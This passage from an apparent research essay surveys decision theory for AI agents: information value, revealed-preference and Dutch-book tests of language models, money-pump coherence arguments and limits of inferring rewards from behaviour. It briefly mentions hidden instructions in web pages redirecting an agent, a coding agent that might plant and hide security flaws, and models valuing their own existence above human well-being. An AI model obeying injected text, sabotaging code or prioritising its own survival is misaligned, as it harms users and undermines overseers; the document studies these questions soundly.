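This exception matters even if AI systems don't have cravings. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that an agent that always gives in to temptation behaves like one whose preferences change before the second choice. An AI agent about to read untrusted web pages might expect hidden instructions there to change what it is trying to do. It would then have a reason to give up its permission to make payments before it starts reading. Kreps's agent, by contrast, is happy to satisfy whatever tastes it turns out to have.

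### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) proves a converse to Good's theorem. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous but violate independence, the agent will refuse free information in at least one choice.

Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Many people have these preferences, but together they violate independence, because each gamble in the second pair is a 25 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

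Suppose the agent is choosing from the second pair, and we offer to tell it first whether the 25 per cent chance has come up. If it accepts and the chance has come up, it will take the certain $3,000, so accepting amounts to choosing a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. It declines the offer because it can then choose the 20 per cent chance of $4,000, which it prefers.

The agent refuses the information because it foresees its later choice and cannot commit to a different one. If it could commit to the $4,000 gamble in advance, the information would not harm it. Wakker takes the result as an argument for independence, but concedes that the argument may look circular, since a defender can always attribute a refusal to some hidden drawback of the information.

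Together, Good's and Wakker's results imply that an agent that meets the other three conditions never refuses free information if and only if it maximises expected utility. If training produces AI systems that violate independence, we can no longer assume that they will always accept free information.

### When more information helps and harms trading agents

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates some of this with an experiment in which ten language models traded, bargained and bid, mostly against copies of themselves, with instructions to maximise their own gains. In the trading game, two agents exchanged units of two resources. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed prices, and a matched pair traded only if the buyer bid at least what the seller asked. With "coarse" information, agents knew how the others ranked the resources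 or, in the auction, the order of buyers' values and of sellers' costs. With "full" information, they knew the exact numbers.

The table gives some of the results, as percentages of the largest total gains the agents could have made.

| Game and model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
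| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In trade, full information helped these models when they were missing good exchanges, but hurt them when they were already finding nearly all the good exchanges. With ten resources instead of two, good exchanges were much harder to find, and full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models. In the auction, full information lowered total gains for nine of the ten.

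In a third game, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. With up to four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70 to 93 per cent, but the agreements became far more lopsided, with their average score falling from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where an equal split scores 1. The lopsidedness counts as harm only if fairness matters, since any agreement created the same total gain.

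### Which exception explains the harm

None of these losses contradicts Good's theorem, which concerns one agent that learns something while everything else stays the same. Full disclosure informed both sides, and total gains can fall while one agent's gains rise. In the trading markets where the second agent had more room to take a larger share, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's gain as the second agent by 11.1 percentage points and cut its partner's by 22.5 points.

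The exception for other players who react fits best. With full information, sellers in the auction asked for more above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in all but one. Suppose an item is worth 90 to a buyer and costs a seller 10. If both know this, and the buyer bids 40 while the seller asks for 60, they lose a trade worth 80. Each might have profited from the information if the other had not had it. The most profitable pairs have the most room to overreach in this way, and in the markets with the widest margins, full information reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models.

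A variation with a mediator supports the same conclusion. Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact values to a third copy of the model, told it to maximise total gains, and let the two traders accept or reject its proposal. In all four models tested, full information produced the best results with a mediator, close to the maximum, although coarse information had been better when the traders negotiated directly. The models could evidently use exact values to find good trades. But the mediator's goal and the rules of the game changed along with the information, so the difference cannot be attributed to the traders' reactions alone.

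The other exceptions have less support. The information was free, and the design included nothing like temptation. Commitment may have mattered in the haggling, where the last offer before the deadline is take-it-or-leave-it. With a limit of six messages, GPT-5.1 held out until that last offer in 17 of 30 negotiations with full information and in 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of the 17, it raised its demand.

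The agents may also have made mistakes. They were set to low reasoning effort in all the main runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price that would have left it with a loss, usually after writing that it should refuse. But all 13 attempts came when it had less than full information, so mistakes of this kind can't explain why full information did harm. Subtler mistakes, such as misjudging how much the other side would concede, could still explain some of the losses in the auction.

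An experimenter could test Good's theorem directly by informing one agent secretly and checking whether that agent's gain falls. Erdogan and colleagues came close in the haggling game, where they gave exact numbers to one side without telling the other. When the seller made the only offer, having exact numbers raised its gain in all ten models, compared with runs where both sides had coarse information. When the buyer made the only offer, the seller's exact numbers left its gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. The theorem predicts no benefit there, because a seller who can only accept or refuse should accept any price above its cost, whatever it knows about the buyer. The decreases are harder to interpret, because the buyers in these runs had also lost the assurance that a profitable price existed and may have offered less. A cleaner comparison would give the buyer the same limited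 information in both conditions.

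## Testing language models for consistent choice

Most of the predictions so far assume that an agent ranks its options consistently, and several assume that it maximises expected utility. Researchers can test both assumptions without knowing the agent's goal, because some combinations of choices are inconsistent whatever the agent wants.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose an agent has £5 to spend on food. Apples cost £1 and loaves cost £2, and the agent buys one apple and two loaves. A week later, apples cost £2 and loaves cost £1, and it spends £5 on two apples and one loaf. Each week, it could have bought the other week's bundle for £4 and had £1 left. If it always has a use for more food, each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle it bought over the other. These two preferences contradict each other, so no utility function explains both purchases.

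GARP rules out cycles like this, however long they are. Let *x*ₜ be the bundle the agent buys at prices *p*ₜ. The purchase reveals that the agent likes *x*ₜ at least as much as any bundle *x*ₛ that would have cost no more, which means any *x*ₛ with *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. Such comparisons can form a chain, from one purchase to a second and from the second to a third. GARP requires that whenever a chain leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ,

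*p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ.

In other words, the agent never buys *x*ₛ when a bundle it likes at least as much is cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian restated it in terms of GARP in 1982. It says that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with the quantities of the goods explains all of them. The proof attaches two numbers to each purchase: a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive value λₜ for an extra pound. For every pair of purchases, the numbers must satisfy

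*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

In the example, the bundle the agent passed up was £1 cheaper both times. The inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂, which cannot both hold. When suitable numbers do exist, they provide a utility function directly:

*U*(*x*) = min over *t* of [*u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ)].

The inequalities guarantee that *U*(*x*ₜ) = *u*ₜ. Any other bundle *x* the agent could have afforded then has *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ) ≤ 0, so its utility is at most *u*ₜ, which makes the agent's choice the best available. The harder half of the proof shows that the numbers *u*ₜ and λₜ exist whenever GARP holds. If all the λₜ must be equal, adding the inequalities around a cycle gives the cyclical monotonicity condition for quasilinear buyers.

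GARP either holds or fails, so it treats small and large violations alike. Economists therefore often report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, they count a comparison only if the bundle the agent passed up cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The index is the highest value of *e* below which no contradiction appears. In the example, each rejected bundle cost four-fifths of the budget, so the contradiction disappears when *e* is below 0.8, and the index is 0.8.

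The index can equal 1 even when the purchases violate GARP. Suppose that in the first week both goods had cost £1 and the agent had bought one apple and two loaves for £3. The other bundle would also have cost £3, so any *e* below 1 removes this comparison and breaks the cycle. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows that a tester can avoid such ties by drawing the prices at random from a continuous range.

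### Why a high score can be easy to get

An agent that chooses at random will often pass a short test. Suppose it picks a random point on each of the two £5 budget lines above. Its first choice costs less than £5 at the second week's prices only if it includes fewer than 5/3 apples, which happens one time in three. Its second choice costs less than £5 at the first week's prices only if it includes fewer than 5/3 loaves, which also happens one time in three. The agent violates GARP only when both happen, so it passes eight times out of nine. If only the budget had changed between the two weeks, and not the prices, it could not have failed.

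Similar prices also make a high index easy to get. If two goods cost £10 and £11 one week and £11 and £10 the next, and the budget stays the same, any pair of choices that uses the whole budget scores at least about 0.91. A good test therefore needs many budgets with very different prices, and a comparison with the results of random choosers.

Even a demanding test can't distinguish considered preferences from a simple rule. A model that always spends its whole budget on the first good in the list satisfies GARP, as long as the list keeps the same order.

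In the best-known early test of a language model, in 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in tasks covering risk, payments over time, sharing with others and food. According to Andrews, its average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments. He accepts that the test was powerful enough for its purpose, but points out that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With three or more goods, choices can form a longer inconsistent cycle even when every pair of purchases is consistent, which cannot happen with two. Later work found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP considerably more often.

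### Rankings of outcomes and moral principles

Budget tests cover only quantities of goods. To test a wider range of preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

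Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models were more decisive and had fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent we would expect from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Andrews considers the strength of this finding contested, because later stress tests found substantial incoherence.

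Part of the disagreement concerns averaging. Mazeika and colleagues put each pair to the models in both orders and combined the answers. This works well if a model has a constant bias towards the first option, because averaging cancels the bias. But if the context changes the ranking, averaging can produce an order that the model doesn't have in any context. Suppose that in one context a model favours A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but C over A 60 per cent of the time. In another context it favours B over A and C over B 60 per cent of the time, but A over C 90 per cent of the time. The model's preferences form a cycle in each context. Averaged across the two contexts, though, it favours A over B, B over C and A over C 65 per cent of the time, which looks like a clear ranking.

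Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found this problem in practice. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of moral violations and asked which was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, which made 21 pairs. Each model compared these pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer instead of sampling answers.

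In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles only about once in 400 sets, so the models' choices clearly had some structure. But the model favoured the higher-ranked violation with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Random draws from several consistent rankings would explain the choices in just 13 sets.

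Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order, four of the five models appeared to have clear and very similar moral rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

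These results show that an average ranking may be a poor guide to what a model will choose in a particular conversation. They don't contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, which covered different models and a much wider range of outcomes. Wasson and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, so the results might improve if the models could deliberate.

### The expected utility conditions

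Reasoning before answering seems to help models choose consistently under risk. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Models that reasoned first met the conditions more often than those that answered at once. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost entirely by their average value.

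The researchers then prompted Qwen3-4B to feel particular emotions. It almost stopped gambling when told to be afraid, and it accepted some gambles worth less on average than the sure payment when told to be angry. Its consistency score fell only slightly. A frightened model may therefore still be close to an expected utility maximiser, but with a different utility function than it had before the prompt.

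The models also preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. This preference alone is consistent with expected utility, since a model may think the unknown chance of winning is less than half. But a model that also preferred the known odds when betting on the opposite result would violate expected utility, because its probabilities for the two results would add up to less than 1.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answered without reasoning first, choosing portfolios based on their average return and standard deviation. The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

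The models did much worse on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding a third portfolio not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The third portfolio in these tests was worse than both of the others in return and risk. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. On a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that adding the third portfolio had changed the odds by a factor of about 15. The models still usually ranked the original two in the same order. Such a change in the odds affects the final choice mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

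The size of the models' aversion to risk also differed. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. A higher β means greater aversion to risk. Estimates ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. By these estimates, Qwen would choose the second and Ministral the first. A user who asks for investment advice without mentioning risk would get a different portfolio depending on the model.

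All twelve models were risk-averse, whereas Qwen3-4B with reasoning was almost risk-neutral, like most of the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested. Reasoning may explain the difference, since a model that has time to calculate each option's average may simply choose the highest. The tasks also differed, and a portfolio's standard deviation draws more attention to risk than a gamble's odds do. Developers can also change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a Llama model towards two chosen values of β, and its choices closely matched both.

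A stricter test of expected utility checks beliefs and preferences together. According to Andrews, nobody seems to have run it on a language model. Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay £1 if it rains and tickets that pay £1 if it doesn't. With £5, when rain tickets cost twice as much as dry tickets, it buys two rain tickets and one dry ticket. With £50, when dry tickets cost twice as much as rain tickets, it buys 10 rain tickets and 20 dry tickets. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent could not have afforded the second bundle the first time. But a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would make the first purchase only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if it thought dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. It would therefore not make both purchases unless its beliefs had changed.

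### Dutch books against forecasts

Inconsistent beliefs can also cost an agent money. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's stated probabilities are open to a Dutch book exactly when they don't fit any single probability distribution.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of those ranges, each in a separate session. In one set of forecasts, the probability of a small fall was 0.4000 and that of a small rise was 0.3833, so the probability of one or the other should have been 0.7833, but the forecast was 0.8167. Someone who bought a third of a bet on each of the two events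 and sold a third of a bet on the combined event would make a profit of about 0.011 whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence doesn't require accuracy. For example, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

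Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent, increasing the guaranteed profit, in some cases about tenfold. Random variation doesn't explain the original incoherence, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

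Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using questions about future events in politics, technology and other areas. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, Dutch books were possible in more than half of the scenarios when each question was asked in a separate conversation. When the questions were asked in one conversation, Dutch books were possible in only 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could evidently apply the rules of probability once they could see their earlier answers.

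### How many agents is one model?

A language model's answer depends on all the text in its context, so adding a note about coffee can change the answer. Nothing automatically carries over from one conversation to the next. Training may give a model similar tendencies across conversations, but it doesn't force separate answers to fit a single ranking or set of probabilities.

Some differences in a model's choices between conversations are harmless. An assistant shopping for a vegetarian should choose differently from one shopping for someone who eats meat, and a model playing a cautious adviser should take fewer risks than one playing a gambler. Andrews therefore recommends testing consistency within a fixed role. Differences due to word order or a phone battery are harder to excuse, since a user would not want either to affect the decision.

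Treating a model as one agent with the same preferences in every use is therefore often misleading. Its choices are usually most consistent within a single conversation under a particular set of instructions. This fits Bergemann and colleagues' treatment of AI preferences as conditional on instructions. It also makes prediction harder, because a forecaster has to know which details of the prompt matter.

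The owner of several copies of a model can lose money even if each copy is consistent. Suppose one copy prefers coffee to tea and another prefers tea to coffee. A trader can charge the first copy a penny to swap the owner's tea for coffee, then charge the second a penny to swap it back. The owner ends up with the original tea and two pence less. Filbry and colleagues suggest giving AI systems an explicit record of their beliefs that carries over between conversations. A similar record of preferences, shared between copies, could help prevent these losses.

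### Whether advanced AI will have to become coherent

Inconsistent agents may not stay inconsistent. An AI system caught in a *money pump*, a series of trades like the one that leaves the drinker paying for her original drink, will score badly in training, and customers will replace it with a better one. On this argument, the systems that remain will behave like expected utility maximisers. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an AI system would care that expected utility is popular among academics. The money-pump argument applies even if the system doesn't care, because incoherent choices leave it worse off whatever it wants.

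Andrews cites some evidence of such a pressure from a 2025 study, in which training a model to predict events accurately also made its forecasts more coherent, although the researchers had not trained it to be coherent. But training only penalises inconsistencies that affect the score. If two users in separate conversations get contradictory forecasts, they may never notice or complain to the developer.

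*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. People in AI safety often say that certain theorems prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with something worse than it could have had. The paper examines these theorems and finds that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not cover what happens to agents that violate its conditions. Dutch book theorems apply to probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoidable losses with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

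Money pumps could fill the gap. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses them to argue that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley replies that these arguments rest on assumptions an AI system might not satisfy. He focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume it.

An agent violates completeness if it has a gap in its preferences, which differs from indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still has no preference with the extra dollar, she has a gap.

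A trader might try to exploit this by offering her the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar. She accepts. The trader then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album, and she accepts again because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she ends up a dollar short. But her preferences didn't require her to accept the second trade. If she follows Thornley's rule of never accepting anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

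If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, the rule never requires her to act against a preference. If the second trade offered only options worse than the egg and the dollar, she would foresee this and refuse the first trade. She can therefore avoid every money pump of this kind without complete preferences, and so without being an expected utility maximiser.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also argues that we cannot infer that an agent maximises expected utility just because it avoids exploitation, but considers the reasons this inference fails useful for deciding how to model advanced AI.

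I think Thornley's reply succeeds against the claim that advanced AI must have complete preferences. It helps much less for an agent with a strict cycle in its preferences, like the drinker's, because that agent can escape the money pump only by refusing a swap it prefers. We should therefore expect training and competition to remove cycles that cause losses more reliably than they remove gaps in preferences.

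An AI agent also can't follow the rule if it has forgotten what it turned down in an earlier conversation. A trader could exploit this by offering the first swap in one conversation and the second in another. Developers could prevent the loss without turning the agent into an expected utility maximiser, either by giving it a record of its past trades or by limiting what it may trade.

### Coherence and the content of goals

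Andrews stresses that even if a developer trained a model to pass all of these tests, its goals could still be anything, because the tests only establish that some utility function and some set of probabilities explain its choices. A model that spends every budget on medicine and one that spends every budget on poison can both score 1 on the cost efficiency index. *Utility Engineering* reports that some fairly coherent models valued their own existence above human well-being.

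Andrews proposes using the tests in training as well as in evaluation, by penalising a model in proportion to its inconsistency. The penalty needs no human judgement about which choices are right, so developers could apply it cheaply and on a large scale. For the same reason, it can't correct a bad goal, and if a model already has one, making its choices more consistent could make it better at achieving that goal. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as a supplement to training on human feedback.

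## Forecasting new choices from observed ones

If an agent's next choice has to be consistent with its earlier ones, a forecaster can use the earlier choices to rule out some of its options, even without knowing the agent's goal.

### Bounds on the next purchase

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) shows how to forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility. The forecaster separately adds each bundle the agent could buy at the new prices to the record of past purchases, and keeps that bundle as a possibility only if the longer record still satisfies GARP.

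Suppose an agent with £10 bought 6 units of one good and 4 of another when both cost £1. The price of the first good then rises to £2 and the agent's income rises to £16. If it now buys *a* units of the first good and spends the rest on the second, its new bundle would have cost

*a* + (16 − 2*a*) = 16 − *a*

at the old prices. When *a* is more than 6, that is less than £10, so the earlier purchase reveals that the agent strictly prefers (6, 4). But (6, 4) costs exactly £16 at the new prices, so the agent can still buy it. A consistent agent therefore buys at most 6 units of the first good, although its budget would stretch to 8.

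The new income in this example is exactly enough to buy the old bundle, so the result is a case of the compensated law of demand. Varian's method also covers other incomes. With £18, the agent can afford 9 units but must buy fewer than 8. With £14, it can't afford the old bundle, so the old purchase doesn't rule out any of the bundles it can afford.

A second observation can give a lower limit. Suppose the agent also once had £20, faced prices of £3 and £1, and bought 4 units of the first good and 8 of the second. That bundle also costs £16 at the new prices. At prices of £3 and £1, a new bundle with *a* units of the first good would have cost 16 + *a* pounds, which is less than £20 if *a* is below 4. The forecast for an income of £16 is now between 4 and 6 units of the first good.

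Both observations are helpful because each old bundle costs exactly the new budget at the new prices. This is rare in real records. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) estimates how purchases change with income at each set of past prices. It then works out which bundle people would have bought at those prices if it had to cost exactly the new budget at the new prices, which gives the tightest bounds that revealed preference allows. Someone testing an AI agent could skip the estimation and vary the agent's budget at each set of past prices until its chosen bundle costs £16 at the new prices.

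If the record already contains a cycle, no new purchase can make it consistent. Blundell and colleagues measure such inconsistencies by how far preferences would have to shift to explain them. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) instead drops the assumption that preferences are transitive and bounds the average purchases of a population whose members have different, unobserved preferences. It also cites earlier work in which, once contradictions between pairs of purchases were ruled out, also ruling out longer cycles barely tightened the bounds. The 2024 method may suit language models, whose rankings can change from one conversation to the next, though it forecasts an average across conversations and not the choice in any particular one.

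Training on consistent choices can also improve statistical forecasts. Andrews cites 2026 work in which a general forecasting model became substantially better at predicting consumers' choices after researchers fine-tuned it on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP.

### Why behaviour does not identify the reward

These bounds never identify the agent's utility function, since many functions fit the same finite record. For agents that act over many steps, even an unlimited record would not be enough. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good.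 Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable reward function, but the behaviour doesn't show that it is the agent's true one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit an agent that always acts optimally. Choose any number Ψ(*s*) as the value of being in each state *s*. If γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, a reward *R* fits the behaviour whenever

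E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΨ(*s*′)] ≤ Ψ(*s*),

with equality for the actions that the agent is willing to take in state *s* and for no others. Here *s*′ is the state that action *a* leads to. The values Ψ are arbitrary, and so is the amount by which each rejected action falls short.

For example, suppose an agent gives the reward at each step half the weight of the reward at the step before. One reward function does not depend on whether the agent is in a server room. A second is the same, except that it adds 5 points for entering the room, subtracts 5 for each further step inside, and subtracts 10 for leaving. If the agent goes in and comes straight out, it gains 5 and then loses 10 at half weight, so the adjustments cancel out. They also cancel out over longer visits. The agent therefore behaves the same way under both functions, although the second appears to reward access to the servers.

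If the agent instead gave each step 90 per cent of the weight of the one before, then under the second reward function, entering the room and leaving immediately would change its total by 5 − 9 = −4, so it would avoid the room. Observing the agent under two discount factors could therefore distinguish the two functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can be enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

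Their result concerns agents that choose partly at random, which helps an observer infer how much better one action is than another. An agent that always takes the better of two actions reveals only which one is better. If it takes the better action 73 per cent of the time, an observer can also work out the difference in value, but only by knowing the rule that turns such differences into probabilities. Under the logistic rule, the difference is 1 with a standard amount of noise and 2 with twice as much.

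A forecaster can predict an optimal agent in the environment she has already studied without knowing its reward, because the same actions are optimal there under every reward that fits its behaviour. Forecasts for a different environment are much less secure. Suppose that during testing an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chances. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B average 5, as do rewards of 0 and 10, or of 1,000 and −990, so the agent's behaviour during testing can't distinguish them. If the action always leads to A after deployment, it could be worth 10, 0 or 1,000 to the agent.

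Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Whatever expected immediate rewards we assign to the actions whose consequences differ between the two environments, some reward function fits the first environment perfectly and gives those actions the assigned rewards in the second. The proof lets the reward depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, we can no longer assign these rewards freely, but we can still choose Ψ.

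### When the agent may be making mistakes

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They define a *planner* *p* as whatever converts a reward *R* into behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The observer sees π and has to infer both *p* and *R*. Any reward fits any behaviour, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

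Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Since an explanation has to generate π, it can't be much shorter than π itself. An explanation that pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores it is only a few lines longer than π. So is one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and pairs it with a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward, which is essentially Shah's trivial utility function again. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would also have to specify the strength of every bias, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer.

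Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't even settle whether the agent wants something or its opposite. If a planner *p* and a reward *R* explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reward −*R*, and reversing both takes very little extra code. An agent that pursues a goal fairly well behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and makes mistakes that lead to the same choices.

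Further observation cannot help here, because the proofs already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their argument also applies to AI systems. The argument matters for forecasting when an agent's abilities change. Suppose a coding agent leaves security flaws in one program out of twenty. This record fits an agent that is trying to write secure code and sometimes fails, but it also fits one that is planting the flaws. In the first case, a more capable version should leave fewer flaws. In the second, it may plant more and hide them better.

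To choose between such explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People seem to share some of them, since they often agree about what another person was trying to do. The same assumptions may work less well for an AI system whose errors are unlike human ones.

### A known objective and an unknown model of the world

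Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reverse the problem. Their observer knows that the agent's objective is to maximise the average of a score *Y* between 0 and 1, and she sees the score that follows each decision. She doesn't know what the agent believes about how the world works.

They represent those beliefs by a causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes, some of them hidden. Write *P*(*V*; *d*) for the actual probabilities of the observed variables *V* when the agent takes decision *d*, and *P̂*(*V*; *d*) for the probabilities in the agent's own model. The agent is *grounded* in an environment if

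*P̂*(*V*; *d*) = *P*(*V*; *d*) for every decision *d*.

A grounded agent is right about the consequences of each of its decisions in its training environment, but it may be wrong about what would happen if someone changed that environment.

Now suppose someone fixes a variable *Z* at the value *z*, which Bellot and colleagues write as do(*z*). The agent's *preference gap* between decisions *d* and *d*′ is the difference in the scores it expects:

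Δ(*d*, *d*′) = Ê[*Y* | do(*z*), *d*] − Ê[*Y* | do(*z*), *d*′].

The observer can rule out *d*′ if there is some *d* for which Δ(*d*, *d*′) is positive under every model that a grounded agent could have. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if she can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one.

Their main theorem gives the smallest value. In cases where *Z* would have been *z* anyway, fixing it changes nothing, so the observed scores still apply. In all other cases the agent may believe anything. To find the worst case for *d*, the observer assumes that *d* would score 0 in all of those cases and *d*′ would score 1. If the agent sees nothing about a case before deciding, she can therefore rule out *d*′ exactly when, for some *d*,

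E(*Y* | *z*; *d*)·*P*(*z*; *d*) > E(*Y* | *z*; *d*′)·*P*(*z*; *d*′) + 1 − *P*(*z*; *d*′).

If the agent first sees some context *c*, such as a patient's age, the left side becomes

E(*Y* | *c*, *z*; *d*)·*P*(*c*, *z*; *d*) / [*P*(*c*, *z*; *d*) + 1 − *P*(*z*; *d*)],

and the right side changes in a similar way. The denominator allows for the possibility that fixing *Z* would bring all the other cases into context *c* as well.

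### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The score is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart.

| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Poor | Fails | Works |
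| 3 | Poor | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Good | Works | Works |
| 5 | Poor | Fails | Fails |

The system now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure good. The data don't settle whether it will choose A or B. Among patients who already had good blood pressure, A worked for half and B worked for all, which favours B, but patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never had good blood pressure in the data. In one model that fits every observation, B works for 80 per cent of patients on the second drug and A works for 20 per cent. In another, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. A grounded system could have either model, and it would choose B under the first and A under the second.

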